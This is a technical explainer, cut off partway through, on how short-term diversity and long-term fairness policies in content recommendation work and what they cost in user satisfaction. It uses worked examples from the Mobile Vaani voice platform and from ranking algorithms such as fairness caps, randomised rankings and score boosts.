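# Diversity and long-term fairness policies in content recommendation, and what they cost in user satisfaction

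## What diversity, fairness and satisfaction mean in a recommender system

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user, such as posts in a social media feed, songs in a playlist or articles at the bottom of a news page. Most of these systems order content by a prediction of what the user will click, watch or like. Some platforms also require short-term diversity or long-term fairness. Short-term diversity means that each list contains several viewpoints or topics. Long-term fairness means that attention, added up over many lists and users, meets a stated division among viewpoints, topics or creators. Both requirements move some items higher than they would rank by prediction alone, so both might leave users less satisfied. How much less, if at all, depends a good deal on how one measures satisfaction.

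Muskaan, Dhaliwal and Seth (2019), in *Fairness and Diversity in the Recommendation and Ranking of Participatory Media Content*, call the different parts of a discussion its aspects. On Mobile Vaani, a voice platform in rural India where people phone in to hear recorded messages, a discussion about feeding small children had four aspects: basic messages on why the right food matters, detailed advice on food groups and cooking, common myths, and families' accounts of what they actually do. In a political discussion, the aspects could be opposing viewpoints.

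Suppose callers tend to finish the family stories and skip the rest. A system that learns from this will predict that the next caller also prefers stories, and will play them first. Few callers listen far down a list, so they mostly hear stories, and almost nobody hears the message at position nine that corrects a common myth. This can happen even if nobody dislikes the myth messages. In recorded calls on a related topic, ranking by predicted preference divided attention among the aspects less evenly than a random order did.

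### From candidates to a ranked list

Recommender systems can't score every item for every user when a page loads, so they usually work in stages. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced these stages through the code that the social network X released in 2025. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts that match the user's interests. Models then score each candidate. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a last step mixes the rest with advertisements.

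The score is a number for how well an item suits a user. One common way to compute it, which De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) explain in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, gives every user and every item a short row of numbers learnt from past behaviour, multiplies the two rows entry by entry and adds up the products. If one of those numbers happens to capture a taste for romance over horror, a user and a film that are both high on it get a high score together. X (2026) describes a newer version of its feed in which a model predicts the probability of fifteen separate actions, among them liking a post, replying to it, pausing over it and blocking its author. The score is then a weighted sum:

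score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. The choice of weights matters as much as the quality of the predictions. Bekavac and Mayer note that under weights X published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, which favours posts that provoke replies, whether or not people enjoyed reading them.

The system sorts the candidates by score, and many platforms then adjust the order before showing the top of the list. Most rules about variety apply at this re-ranking stage. X, for instance, marks down further posts by an author who already appears in the list. Re-ranking cannot make the list varied if the candidates are all alike, as Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023) point out in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*

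Some platforms can do without the separate stages. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports a live test at Yandex Music in which one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two layers of ranking, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%. In such a system, a rule about variety has to change either the model's training or its finished output.

### Why small differences in score become large differences in attention

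People do not read a list evenly. Many start at the top and stop at the first thing that is good enough, as *Fair ranking* (2022) describes. Researchers call the result position bias, and *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines it as the share of users who examine the item at a given rank. One can measure it by tracking people's eyes, or by swapping items between ranks and watching what happens to the clicks. A standard model, used for example in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025), splits a click into two parts:

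P(click) = P(item is relevant to the user) × P(user examines that rank)

The fall is steeper in some media than in others. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found that on a platform for short-term jobs, the chance of a user marking an entry as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points between rank 1 and rank 16. The researchers had not shuffled the order, so part of that drop may reflect better entries at the top. Muskaan and colleagues report that on a phone line, where a listener cannot glance ahead, the probability of reaching an item drops rapidly with its rank.

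Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give the clearest illustration of what follows. Six job applicants have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The first three are men and the last three are women. Sorting by score puts the men on top. Now assume that attention at rank j is proportional to 1/log(1 + j), a common assumption in research on search engines. With the top rank set to 1, the six ranks receive 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. The men average 0.71 and the women 0.39, which is about 45% less attention for a difference in relevance of 0.03. (The paper's own figure of 30% corresponds to the absolute gap.)

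The example assumes the scores are correct, so better prediction would not reduce the inequality. The inequality comes from the list itself, a point De Pasquale and colleagues make about ranking in general. In practice, the scores are also inaccurate. Items that ranked high last month got more clicks just because of their position, and a model trained on those clicks without correcting for this will rank them high again.

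The attention an item or group receives is usually called exposure, but studies count it differently. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems*, count the users whose lists include an item, whatever its rank. Singh and Joachims weight each appearance by an assumed attention curve. Muskaan and colleagues count how often somebody actually heard the item. An aspect that always appears at rank ten looks well served on the first measure and badly served on the other two.

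### Diversity in one list, fairness over many

Some authors use "diversity" and "fairness" interchangeably, but either can hold without the other. Let A and B be two viewpoints, and let each user see a list of four items:

- Fair but not diverse: half the users see A A A A, and the other half see B B B B.
- Diverse but not fair (if the aim is equal shares): every user sees A A A B.

Exposure also depends on rank. If every user sees A B A B, the two viewpoints have equal numbers of items, but under the attention curve above, A receives 59% of the exposure and B 41%, because A always comes first. Swapping A and B in every other list removes the gap without making any list less varied.

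Fairness is judged over many lists because two equally relevant items cannot both occupy the top rank, so no single ranking can give each the attention it deserves. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) therefore adds up attention over a series of rankings and lets an item that lost out in one list catch up in a later one. The paper defines equity as attention proportional to relevance. It contrasts this with equality, which gives every item the same attention whatever its relevance and might suit a page listing election candidates. A platform can also set a minimum share of attention for each group and let the predictions determine the rest. No formula settles which of these is fair, so the platform manager, meaning whoever sets the rules that the ranking must follow, has to decide.

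The two requirements also have different beneficiaries. Singh and Joachims argue that a diversified ranking still serves only the user, who may be uncertain about what they want or bored by the fifth similar item, whereas fairness is also owed to the items being ranked. Variety that users want should therefore not reduce their satisfaction and may increase it. There is no similar reason to expect this of fairness, although it might reduce satisfaction only slightly. The two requirements can also conflict. In an example from *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022), women make up 10% of a pool of job applicants. A system built for diversity would aim to show equal numbers of men and women, while one common fairness rule, statistical parity, would show 90% men and 10% women.

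A study of long-term fairness should report its time horizon alongside its result. Muskaan and colleagues set out to meet their fairness targets over 100 hours of programming, which is about a month at three hours a day. A platform that wants to know whether small creators give up for lack of an audience may have to wait many months. Groups can change over such periods. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) discusses work on groups defined by popularity, where an item that starts out unpopular may not stay that way. Whether a fairness policy lowers or raises satisfaction could also depend on the horizon. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest that enforcing fairness at every step may reduce engagement significantly in the short run, but that a healthier mix of creators may make up for this later. A two-week test can detect the initial loss but miss the later gain.

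### Fairness to whom, and diversity for whom

A platform may owe fairness to viewpoints, topics, creators (the people or organisations whose content it recommends) or users, and a rule written for one of these may do nothing for another. If a single large broadcaster produces most of the items for a minority viewpoint, guaranteeing that viewpoint a share of exposure also guarantees the broadcaster an audience. On the same platform, a guarantee for small creators might give more exposure to two hundred newcomers who all hold the majority view.

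Fairness to users usually concerns whether some people get worse recommendations than others, whereas fairness to items usually concerns exposure (Rampisela, 2025, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*). User fairness matters here because a diversity rule may reduce satisfaction more for some users than for others. Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2018), in *User Fairness in Recommender Systems*, tested two algorithms that spread recommendations over a wider range of items and found that the disparity among users grew as the spread increased. A small average loss in satisfaction may therefore mean no loss for most people and a large loss for a few.

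"Diversity" is similarly ambiguous. Individual diversity is the variety that one person gets, and aggregate diversity is the variety across the whole audience. In Spotify's podcast tests, which Bengani and colleagues summarise, personalised recommendations reduced the diversity of what each listener streamed by 11.5% but raised the diversity of all streams together by almost 6%. Each listener settled into a narrower niche, but the niches differed from one another. A platform could truthfully report either number as its effect on diversity.

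### Measuring inequality and variety

Researchers most often describe the division of exposure with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. Put the exposures of n groups in order from smallest, x₁, to largest, xₙ. Then

G = Σ (2j − n − 1) xⱼ / (n Σ xⱼ), with both sums running over j = 1 to n

Suppose three aspects have shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The multipliers are −2, 0 and 2, so the numerator is 0.6, and dividing by 3 gives a Gini of 0.2. Equal shares give 0. The maximum is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.67 for three groups, 0.8 for five, and close to 1 only for very many. A Gini of 0.6 is therefore near the worst possible result for three viewpoints, but well short of it for ten thousand creators. Rampisela shows that several fairness measures have this defect of never reaching the ends of their nominal range. The Gini coefficient also treats equal shares as the ideal, so a ranking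 can fully meet a policy that sets a floor of 5% for each group and still have a high Gini.

For the variety of a single list, Muskaan and colleagues use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, which comes from the study of market concentration. Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A list with only one aspect gives 1, and a list divided equally among three gives 0.33, so lower means more varied. Applied to the two viewpoints above, and ignoring rank, the measures separate the cases cleanly:

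| What users see | Gini of total exposure | Herfindahl-Hirschman index of each list |
|---|---|---|
| Half see A A A A, half see B B B B | 0 | 1 |
| All see A A A B | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Both measures need somebody to have sorted the items into groups first. Intra-list similarity does not. It takes every pair of items in a list, computes how alike the two are, and averages the results:

intra-list similarity = (sum of similarity over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

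A list of three items with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 has an average similarity of 0.4. Many papers instead report the average dissimilarity, under the name intra-list diversity. Both measures depend on the similarity function. A function that compares vocabulary will rate two articles on the same tax bill as near duplicates, even if one supports the bill and the other attacks it.

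### Five stand-ins for satisfaction

Satisfaction here means how good users judge their experience to be. Platforms mostly record engagement instead (clicks, time spent, likes and return visits). *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) starts from the premise that users' behavior doesn't fully reveal what benefits them. Studies of diversity and fairness use at least five substitute measures for satisfaction, and a policy can appear to reduce satisfaction substantially on one measure but not at all on another.

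Clicks are plentiful and immediate. They record that a title or thumbnail attracted the user at a given rank, before the user had seen the content. They are usually summarized by the click-through rate, the share of displayed recommendations that users click. This rate can fall when a policy ranks unfamiliar items first, even if the users who open them are glad they did.

Watch time or listening time comes after the click, so it partly reflects the content. It also rises with the length of the item and when people simply leave things playing. Many Mobile Vaani callers never pressed a button and listened to whatever was playing. For its preference scores, the 2019 study counted hearing more than 45% of an item as a positive interaction, and the researchers had to narrow some 30,000 callers down to 2,078 who seemed to be making choices.

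Retention means whether users come back. It is closer to a user's overall judgment of the service, and one misleading headline affects it less. But it changes slowly and has many causes, including whether users have an alternative. A short experiment may also be too small to detect an effect that would matter over a year.

Survey answers are the only one of the five in which users state a judgement. Platforms ask about single items ("was this worth your time?") or about the whole experience over a session, a day or a week, and a user could rate every item well and still regret the time spent on them. Surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than engagement logs, so platforms train models to predict answers for the majority of users, who never give any. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms had found at least one such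 prediction that correlated with long-term retention. Other predictions did not, depending on the wording of the question and on how the platform defined retention, and the report identified no clear public evidence on the matter.

Predicted preference is the weakest substitute for user satisfaction, but it is often the only one available in tests without live users. Muskaan and colleagues treated the exposure each item would get under a ranking by predicted preference as ideal, and measured how far each fairness policy departed from it. On this measure, a policy that changes how exposure is divided can only register as a loss, never as a gain. If the model predicted preferences poorly, callers might not have minded the change, or might have preferred it.

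## How a policy becomes a ranked list

Software has to turn a monthly target, such as "every aspect gets at least 5% of all listening", into an order for each list, including which message a caller hears first. The procedure that Muskaan and colleagues designed for Mobile Vaani is one of the simplest ways to do this. It is a good starting point because the more elaborate methods mostly replace one or two of its steps.

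### The Mobile Vaani algorithm

Mobile Vaani works like a radio station, with set hours for each topic. Agriculture might run on Mondays from four to six, and health from six to eight. During a topic's hours, callers hear a list of messages about it one after another, and the software makes a new list at regular intervals. In the researchers' tests, it made a list of ten messages every hour.

Before any ranking, moderators listen to each new message, mark which aspect it belongs to and rate it from 1 to 5. A classifier then predicts whether callers will like it. The platform had too little data on most individuals to predict this for each person, so the researchers sorted callers by taste into five groups and trained a classifier for each group. Only messages that a group is predicted to like go into that group's ranking.

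The messages that pass also determine the group's measured preference among aspects. If 100 messages pass and 80 belong to aspect A, A's preference share is 80%. Because the share is based on the number of messages, an aspect whose supporters record many will have a high share even if callers like each one no more than any other message.

The ranking then goes as follows:

1. Estimate the total exposure available, by multiplying the number of callers expected in the topic's hours by the number of messages each is likely to hear. Mobile Vaani's operator limits usage each hour to stay within its budget, so both numbers are fairly steady.
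2. Divide this total among the aspects.
3. Divide each aspect's portion among its messages. The result is a target, D, for each message.
4. Count how often callers have actually heard each message. This is E.
5. Sort the messages by D − E, so that the one furthest short of its target comes first.
6. Go down the sorted messages and fill the list from the top, passing over any message whose aspect already has as many places as it may have.
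7. Play the list, update E, and return to step 5 for the next list.

Platform managers make their choices at steps 2 and 3, and the two options at each step combine into four policies. At step 2, they can divide exposure by preference shares and raise any aspect that falls below a minimum (an exposure floor), or they can give every aspect equal exposure. At step 3, they can treat all messages within an aspect equally or give more exposure to those with higher ratings. For example, if an aspect has 175 hearings to distribute among three messages rated 5, 4 and 3, equal treatment gives each message about 58, while weighting by rating gives them about 73, 58 and 44.

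When an unpopular aspect is guaranteed airtime, there may be few messages that callers are likely to enjoy to fill it. The researchers considered including messages that the classifier had rejected, or entering the same messages more than once. They chose to divide the aspect's whole allowance among the few messages that pass the classifier. Each of those messages therefore gets a lot of airtime, even if the moderators rated it poorly.

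Other platforms may have their target shares set by an outside requirement. *Producer-Fairness in Sequential Bundle Recommendation* (2025) gives the example of a legal duty to show a certain proportion of domestic products. The paper defines a session as perfectly fair only if each group's share of exposure equals its target, so exceeding the target counts as a failure just as falling short does, whereas a minimum share would rule out only falling short.

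### The cap on each aspect

Step 6 comes from *Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2017), in which a manager sets, for every k, a cap on how many items of each kind may appear in the top k places. The algorithm fills the list from the top, each time taking the best remaining item that breaks no cap. On Mobile Vaani, an aspect's cap in the top k places is k times its target share. An aspect with a target of one half may hold at most one of the top two places, two of the top four and five of the top ten.

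Celis and colleagues proved that this algorithm finds the best possible list, although algorithms that take the best option at each step often do badly overall. The result holds as long as each item belongs to only one kind, the manager sets caps but no minimums, and placing better items higher increases a list's value. The proof compares any best possible list with the algorithm's list. At the first rank where they differ, the algorithm has placed the best permitted item, so moving that item to the same rank in the other list breaks no cap and cannot lower the total value. Repeating this down the list makes the two lists identical.

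The proof does not apply to items that belong to several kinds. If a message can have three labels, such as aspect, language and the speaker's gender, then even deciding whether any permitted list exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. When there are plenty of items to choose from, Celis and colleagues offer a fast approximation. With up to three labels per item, its list may exceed the caps by a factor of two and is guaranteed only a fifth of the best possible value. They expect it to do better than that in practice.

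Muskaan and colleagues made two changes when they borrowed this algorithm, and their change to the meaning of "value" matters a good deal for satisfaction. Celis and colleagues intended "value" to mean the quality of the list for the user. On Mobile Vaani, the value of a message is D − E, the exposure it still lacks. The proof therefore establishes that each list makes up as much missing exposure as the caps allow, but not how much callers will enjoy it. Callers' tastes enter only earlier, through the classifier and, under the floor policies, through the targets.

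The other change applies when no remaining item fits under the caps. Celis and colleagues' algorithm stops and reports that the problem has no solution. The Mobile Vaani version takes the top remaining message and breaks the cap, because a phone line cannot go silent.

### Three hours with three aspects

Suppose a topic has aspects A, B and C, messages within an aspect are interchangeable, and 100 people call every hour. All of them hear the first message, 50 reach the second and 25 reach the third. Each hour produces 175 hearings, so three hours produce 525, and equal exposure gives each aspect a target of 175 over the three hours. The cap on each aspect's messages in the top p places is p times its one-third share, rounded up. For the top one, two and three places, this gives 0.33, 0.67 and 1, which all become 1 after rounding up, so each list of three has one message from each aspect.

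| Hour | Exposure still missing (A, B, C) | Order played | Total hearings afterwards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175, 175, 175 | A-B-C | 100, 50, 25 |
| 2 | 75, 125, 150 | C-B-A | 125, 100, 125 |
| 3 | 50, 75, 50 | B-A-C | 175, 200, 150 |

The final Gini coefficient is 0.063. If the software had played A-B-C every hour, the totals would have been 300, 150 and 75, with a Gini of 0.286. The individual lists are equally varied in both cases.

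The algorithm could have hit the targets exactly by playing A-B-C, then B-C-A, then C-A-B, which gives every aspect 175 hearings. It misses this solution because in hour 2 it ranks the aspects by their current shortfall, without planning for hour 3. *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (2026) describes the same weakness in its own re-ranker, which also fills lists one place at a time and keeps a record of past exposure. The method takes little compute but isn't guaranteed to give the best long-run result. If the example runs for six hours instead of three, the error shrinks in relative terms: the gap between the most and least heard aspects is still 50 hearings, but the total doubles and the Gini falls to 0.032.

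Suppose callers like A messages with probability 0.8, B messages with probability 0.5 and C messages with probability 0.2. If the platform played only A, callers would like 420 of the 525 hearings. They would like 330 with the fixed order A-B-C, and 270 with the algorithm's three lists. Variety therefore reduces the number of liked hearings by 90, and long-term fairness reduces it by another 60. This assumes that a caller's chance of liking a message does not depend on what they have just heard. If callers tire of a third A message in a row, they would like fewer than 420 hearings when the platform plays only A, and the reduction from variety would be smaller than 90.

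### The rounding problem

Equal shares among three aspects happen to produce sensible caps. Unequal shares often don't, and Muskaan and colleagues give no rule for rounding. Take preference shares of 80%, 16% and 4%, and a floor of 10%. The floor lifts C to 10%, and A and B divide the other 90% in their old proportion, which leaves targets of 75%, 15% and 10%. For a list of three, the caps before rounding are:

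| Aspect | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (75%) | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| B (15%) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| C (10%) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Rounding up gives A caps of 1, 2 and 3, so A may fill every place and the diversity rule has no effect. Rounding down gives all three aspects a cap of 0 at rank 1, so no message may go first, and the software falls back on the message with the largest D − E. If that message belongs to A, A has used its one allowed place in the top two. B and C are still allowed none, so the software uses the fallback again at rank 2.

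Longer lists help a little. If caps are rounded up, A first has to make room for something else at rank 4, where its cap is exactly 3 (4 × 0.75). Few callers on a phone line get that far. The researchers tested ten-message lists with a floor of 5%, so an aspect at the floor has a cap of 0.5 for the entire list (10 × 0.05). That rounds up to one message or down to none.

The sort by D − E still works in all these cases. C's messages move up the list as they fall behind their targets, so C may well get its 10% over a month. But any variety within a single list is a by-product of the sort, so some callers may hear three A messages in a row.

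*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), which describes LinkedIn's search for job candidates, does specify the rounding. For a group with target share p, the top k results must contain at least p × k members, rounded down. This guarantees B a place only by rank 7 and C only by rank 10. No rounding rule can do much better with three places, because 10% of three is less than one. A manager who wants C in every short list has to over-represent it on purpose, or C will appear in some lists and not in others. Muskaan and colleagues mention rules of this kind, such as always including one message from an important aspect, or never playing two messages from the same aspect in a row.

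### A limit on how much worse a list may get

The Mobile Vaani algorithm sets no lower limit on how well a list must suit the people who hear it. Biega and colleagues do set one. To keep attention proportional to relevance over many rankings, their method searches for the order of each new list that minimises

Σ |(Aᵢ + attention at the new rank) − (Rᵢ + rᵢ)|

where Aᵢ is the attention item i has received so far, Rᵢ is its accumulated relevance and rᵢ is its relevance in the current list. The search may only consider orders whose quality is at least θ times that of the order by relevance. To measure quality, the method adds up the relevance of the items with smaller weights at lower ranks, then divides by the same sum for the order by relevance. With θ = 1, only equally relevant items can change places. With θ = 0, any order will do.

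In the three-aspect example, if the probabilities of liking serve as relevance, the order B-A-C has a quality of 0.89 and C-B-A has 0.72. A quality threshold of 0.8 rules out every order that starts with C. C could then be placed second at best, which would give it at most 150 hearings in three hours, fewer than the 175 needed for equal exposure.

The choice of definition matters more in this case than the choice of algorithm. Biega and colleagues would make exposure proportional to relevance, which gives A, B and C 280, 175 and 70 hearings rather than 175 each. The fixed order A-B-C already gives them 300, 150 and 75, so a platform that adopts this definition would hardly need to change anything. Requiring exactly equal exposure would lose about a fifth of the liked hearings.

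The method guarantees a minimum quality for each list, measured by predicted relevance, and improves fairness only as far as that limit permits. In simulations with Airbnb listings, unfairness sometimes grew steadily under strict limits because the software kept reverting to the order by relevance. This was partly a side effect of a shortcut that reduced the number of candidates. In an artificial dataset where relevance fell exponentially down the list and only the top item got any attention, keeping even half of the original quality left no room to reorder anything. However, lists often lost less quality than the limit allowed.

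The search is also slow because ranking n items this way takes n² yes-or-no variables, so the researchers reordered only 100 candidates at a time. They also tested a baseline that had no quality limit and sorted items by how much attention each was owed. On the Airbnb data, this baseline kept unfairness from growing much over time. It is essentially the D − E sort, with accumulated relevance in place of the manager's target. Later work such as *What's in a Query* (2025) keeps the same setting, in which software has to reorder each list without information about future requests.

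### Randomised rankings

Rotating three orders solves the three-aspect example exactly, but finding such a rotation for sixty items with unequal targets takes some work. Singh and Joachims make the problem solvable with standard software by assigning probabilities to rankings instead of choosing a single order, so that 60% of users might get one ranking and 40% another.

Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that item i appears at rank j, uᵢ its relevance and vⱼ the share of users who look at rank j. The problem is to

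maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ

subject to three conditions: the probabilities for each item add up to 1, the probabilities for each rank add up to 1, and exposure meets the fairness policy. A floor for item i, for instance, is the condition Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ ≥ floor. All of this is linear in the probabilities, which makes it a linear programme, a type of problem with fast and exact solution methods. The solution is a table of probabilities, and a result known as the Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem says that any such table is a weighted mixture of ordinary rankings. The software computes that mixture and draws one ranking from it for each user.

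Suppose the manager of the three-aspect platform wants one message from each aspect in every list and a floor of 20% of exposure for each. A caller hears 1.75 messages on average, so the floor is 0.35 messages per caller. The order A-B-C gives C only 0.25. The best solution plays A-B-C to 60% of callers and A-C-B to the other 40%, which gives C 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35. Expected liked hearings over three hours fall by 3%, from 330 to 321. Under equal exposure, one solution plays the three rotations of A-B-C with equal probability, and expected liked hearings fall by 20%, from 330 to 262.5.

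This method has the strongest guarantee of those here. If the relevance scores and the attention curve are correct, no other randomised ranking that meets the policy serves users better. However, the policy holds only on average over many draws, so a single list can be as one-sided as before unless the manager adds a separate rule about variety. Singh and Joachims also suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that anyone who repeats a search sees the same order. On the phone line, the same 60% of callers would then always hear C last.

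How much ranking quality is lost by requiring equal exposure depends heavily on how relevant the items are. Singh and Joachims return to their six job applicants and require equal average exposure for men and women. The quality score falls from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or 0.4%. They then suppose that the women's relevance is close to zero. The constraint does not depend on relevance, so it produces the same ranking as before, and roughly every other position now goes to an unsuitable applicant.

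Speed is also a problem here. A list of 60 items has 3,600 unknown probabilities, and the mixture can need up to 3,482 different rankings. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021), which uses the same two steps, reports that solving the linear programme makes ranking much less efficient. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (2022) gives a faster method for lists that many users request, which works with each item's exposure instead of its probability at every rank. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) extends the programme to short lists that show only some of the candidates, as most feeds do.

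### Soft constraints

A floor in a linear programme is a hard constraint: the ranking has to meet it however much relevance that costs. A soft constraint puts a price on missing the target, and the software weighs this price against relevance. De Pasquale and colleagues favour soft constraints that apply over a period of time, and they describe a very simple one. Before sorting, the software raises the score of every item whose group is behind schedule:

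adjusted score = predicted score + γ × shortfall

The shortfall is the exposure the group should have received by now minus what it has received, or zero if the group is on schedule. γ sets how strongly the shortfall affects the ranking.

Suppose each of the three aspects has a target of 175 hearings over three hours, or 58.3 after the first hour. If the first list is A-B-C, they get 100, 50 and 25 hearings, which leaves B 8.3 behind and C 33.3 behind. With γ = 0.02, the adjusted scores for A, B and C are 0.80, 0.67 and 0.87, so the second list is C-A-B. With γ = 0.01, they are 0.80, 0.58 and 0.53, so the second list is A-B-C again, and C doesn't reach the top place until the third hour. The table compares the full three hours under each method. Every row except the first assumes that each list contains one message from each aspect.

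| Method | Hearings (A, B, C) | Gini | Liked hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 525, 0, 0 | 0.667 | 420 |
| Fixed order A-B-C | 300, 150, 75 | 0.286 | 330 |
| Randomised, 20% floor | 300, 120, 105 | 0.248 | 321 |
| Score boost, γ = 0.01 | 250, 125, 150 | 0.159 | 292.5 |
| Score boost, γ = 0.02 | 200, 175, 150 | 0.063 | 277.5 |
| Sort by D − E | 175, 200, 150 | 0.063 | 270 |
| Randomised, equal exposure | 175, 175, 175 | 0 | 262.5 |

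The stronger boost ends with the same Gini as the D − E sort but a few more liked hearings. Both methods leave one aspect 25 hearings above its target. With the boost, that aspect is the popular one, because predicted preference still affects the order. In the D − E sort, preference has no influence once the targets are set. The difference in liked hearings is too small in this example to read much into, but it would tend to be larger on a platform with good predictions for each individual.

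Engineers first used the boost as a rule of thumb. De Pasquale and colleagues show that it also follows from the exposure-constrained ranking problem. Their derivation multiplies each group's exposure shortfall by a weight and subtracts the total from the users' utility. For any given weights, the best list sorts items by score plus their group's weight. After each list, the method raises the weight for groups that fell behind and lowers it for groups that got ahead. If the steps are proportional to the gap, each weight ends up proportional to the group's accumulated shortfall, which is the boost in the formula.

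A soft constraint does not guarantee that a group meets its target. With γ = 0.01, B received only 125 of its 175 hearings. The boost for a group with very low predicted scores can also take a long time to grow large enough to matter. A hard floor therefore seems better for content that has to reach people however unpopular it is, such as the correction of a dangerous health myth. A soft constraint is probably enough when the manager just wants less concentration and would rather not annoy users to get it.

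Many current systems use some variant of this. *The Attention Market* (2026) describes adding a learned fairness score to the ranking score as the typical approach when lists have to be re-ranked one at a time. *FARE* (2026), which deals with financial content, sets targets that groups can overshoot as well as fall short of, so it also lowers the scores of groups that are above their targets. Fairness can also be built into the model's training. In *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation* (2025), Lu, Shi and colleagues reward a short-video recommender both for clicks and for showing less popular videos, although they tested it only on simulated users.

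### Diversifying by similarity

All the methods so far need someone to sort the items into groups. When there are millions of items and no obvious groups, platforms can instead require the items in a list to differ from one another. The best-known method, maximal marginal relevance, fills the list from the top, each time adding the candidate with the highest score, which is its relevance minus a penalty for resembling an item already in the list.

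A determinantal point process judges the whole set at once. Each item has a quality score q and a row of numbers that describes its content. For two items, if those rows have length 1 and their similarity is s, the probability of choosing the pair is proportional to

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Two films, each with quality 0.8, and a similarity of 0.95 get a score of 0.04. A film with quality 0.8 and a play with quality 0.5, with a similarity of 0.2, get 0.15. The mixed pair is almost four times as likely to be selected, although the play is a weaker match for the user. For larger sets, the last factor becomes the squared volume that the items span, which is close to zero if any of them are near copies.

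*Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system in the app of pass Culture, a French government scheme that gives people aged 15 to 20 credit to spend on books, cinema, theatre and the like. One model retrieves 1,000 activities for a user, and a determinantal point process picks 60 of them. The app then sorts the 60 by popularity, which weakens the effect quite a bit for anybody who looks only at the top of the page, because the 60 are chosen for variety but not ordered for it.

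Ibrahim and colleagues draw the 60 items at random, so a user who refreshes the page gets a different selection. They also expected random draws to produce more varied training data. An earlier system at YouTube added items one by one to make the determinant as large as possible, which always gives a new user the same first set.

None of this guarantees any particular group a share of exposure. *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets editors set a target distribution, such as equal numbers of mentions for two political parties. In the paper's experiments, the target was 40% articles that mention no party and 15% for each of four kinds of political article, such as those that mention only governing parties. Two re-rankers designed to match a stated distribution matched the target's level of party balance on all three news datasets, while maximal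 marginal relevance did not match it on any of them. On an English-language dataset, that method gave every kind of article the same share, which was more equal than the target. On a German one, its lists remained clearly less balanced than the target.

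## Mathematical models of what the policies cost

A diversity or fairness policy rules out some rankings. If a platform was already choosing the ranking with the highest predicted value, the best of the remaining rankings can equal it but never beat it:

highest value among permitted rankings ≤ highest value among all rankings

This is why every policy in the three-aspect example reduced the number of liked hearings. A better algorithm can bring the loss closer to its minimum, but it can't turn it into a gain.

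If a policy raises clicks or satisfaction in an experiment, and the result isn't due to chance, the old ranking was not maximising what the experiment measured. It may have relied on wrong predictions of what users like. A caller who has only heard family stories gives the system no evidence about how they would react to a message on myths, and De Pasquale and colleagues note that varied content helps a system learn about users whose preferences are uncertain. The old ranking may also have been optimised only for short-term results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports a long live test in which training a recommender on signals from users' later activity raised both engagement and retention.

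*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) argues that much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and variety comes from judging a list by the total value of its items, when users consume only a few of them. Suppose a user wants a romance on 70% of evenings and an action film on the other 30%, and the platform doesn't know which kind of evening it is. A film of the wrong genre is worth nothing to the user, and the value of each film of the right genre is drawn independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The expected values of ten recommended films add up to 7.0 for ten romances and 5.8 for seven romances and three action films, so the mixed list looks 17% worse. But if the user watches only the best film on the list, its expected value is 2.05 for the ten romances and 2.37 for the mixed list, which makes the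 mixed list 15% better.

The ideal mixture depends on how much the films differ in quality. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best long list has about 60% romances, because after a few romances another one adds little. If a few films are vastly better than the rest, adding more romances remains worthwhile, because one of them may be exceptional and romance is the genre the user is more likely to want. The share of romances can then rise to 84% or more.

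This argument supports short-term diversity but gives little support for long-term fairness, since the three action films could come from the same studio every night. It also depends on users choosing the best item from the list. Mobile Vaani callers hear messages one after another, so the total value of what they hear may be a better measure for them.

### What determines the size of the cost

Moving attention from one group to a less relevant one reduces user satisfaction by the amount moved times the difference in relevance. In the three-aspect example, the 20% floor moved 30 hearings from B to C, where the chance of liking a message is 0.3 lower, so there were nine fewer liked hearings. If the groups were equally relevant, any division of attention would give the same satisfaction.

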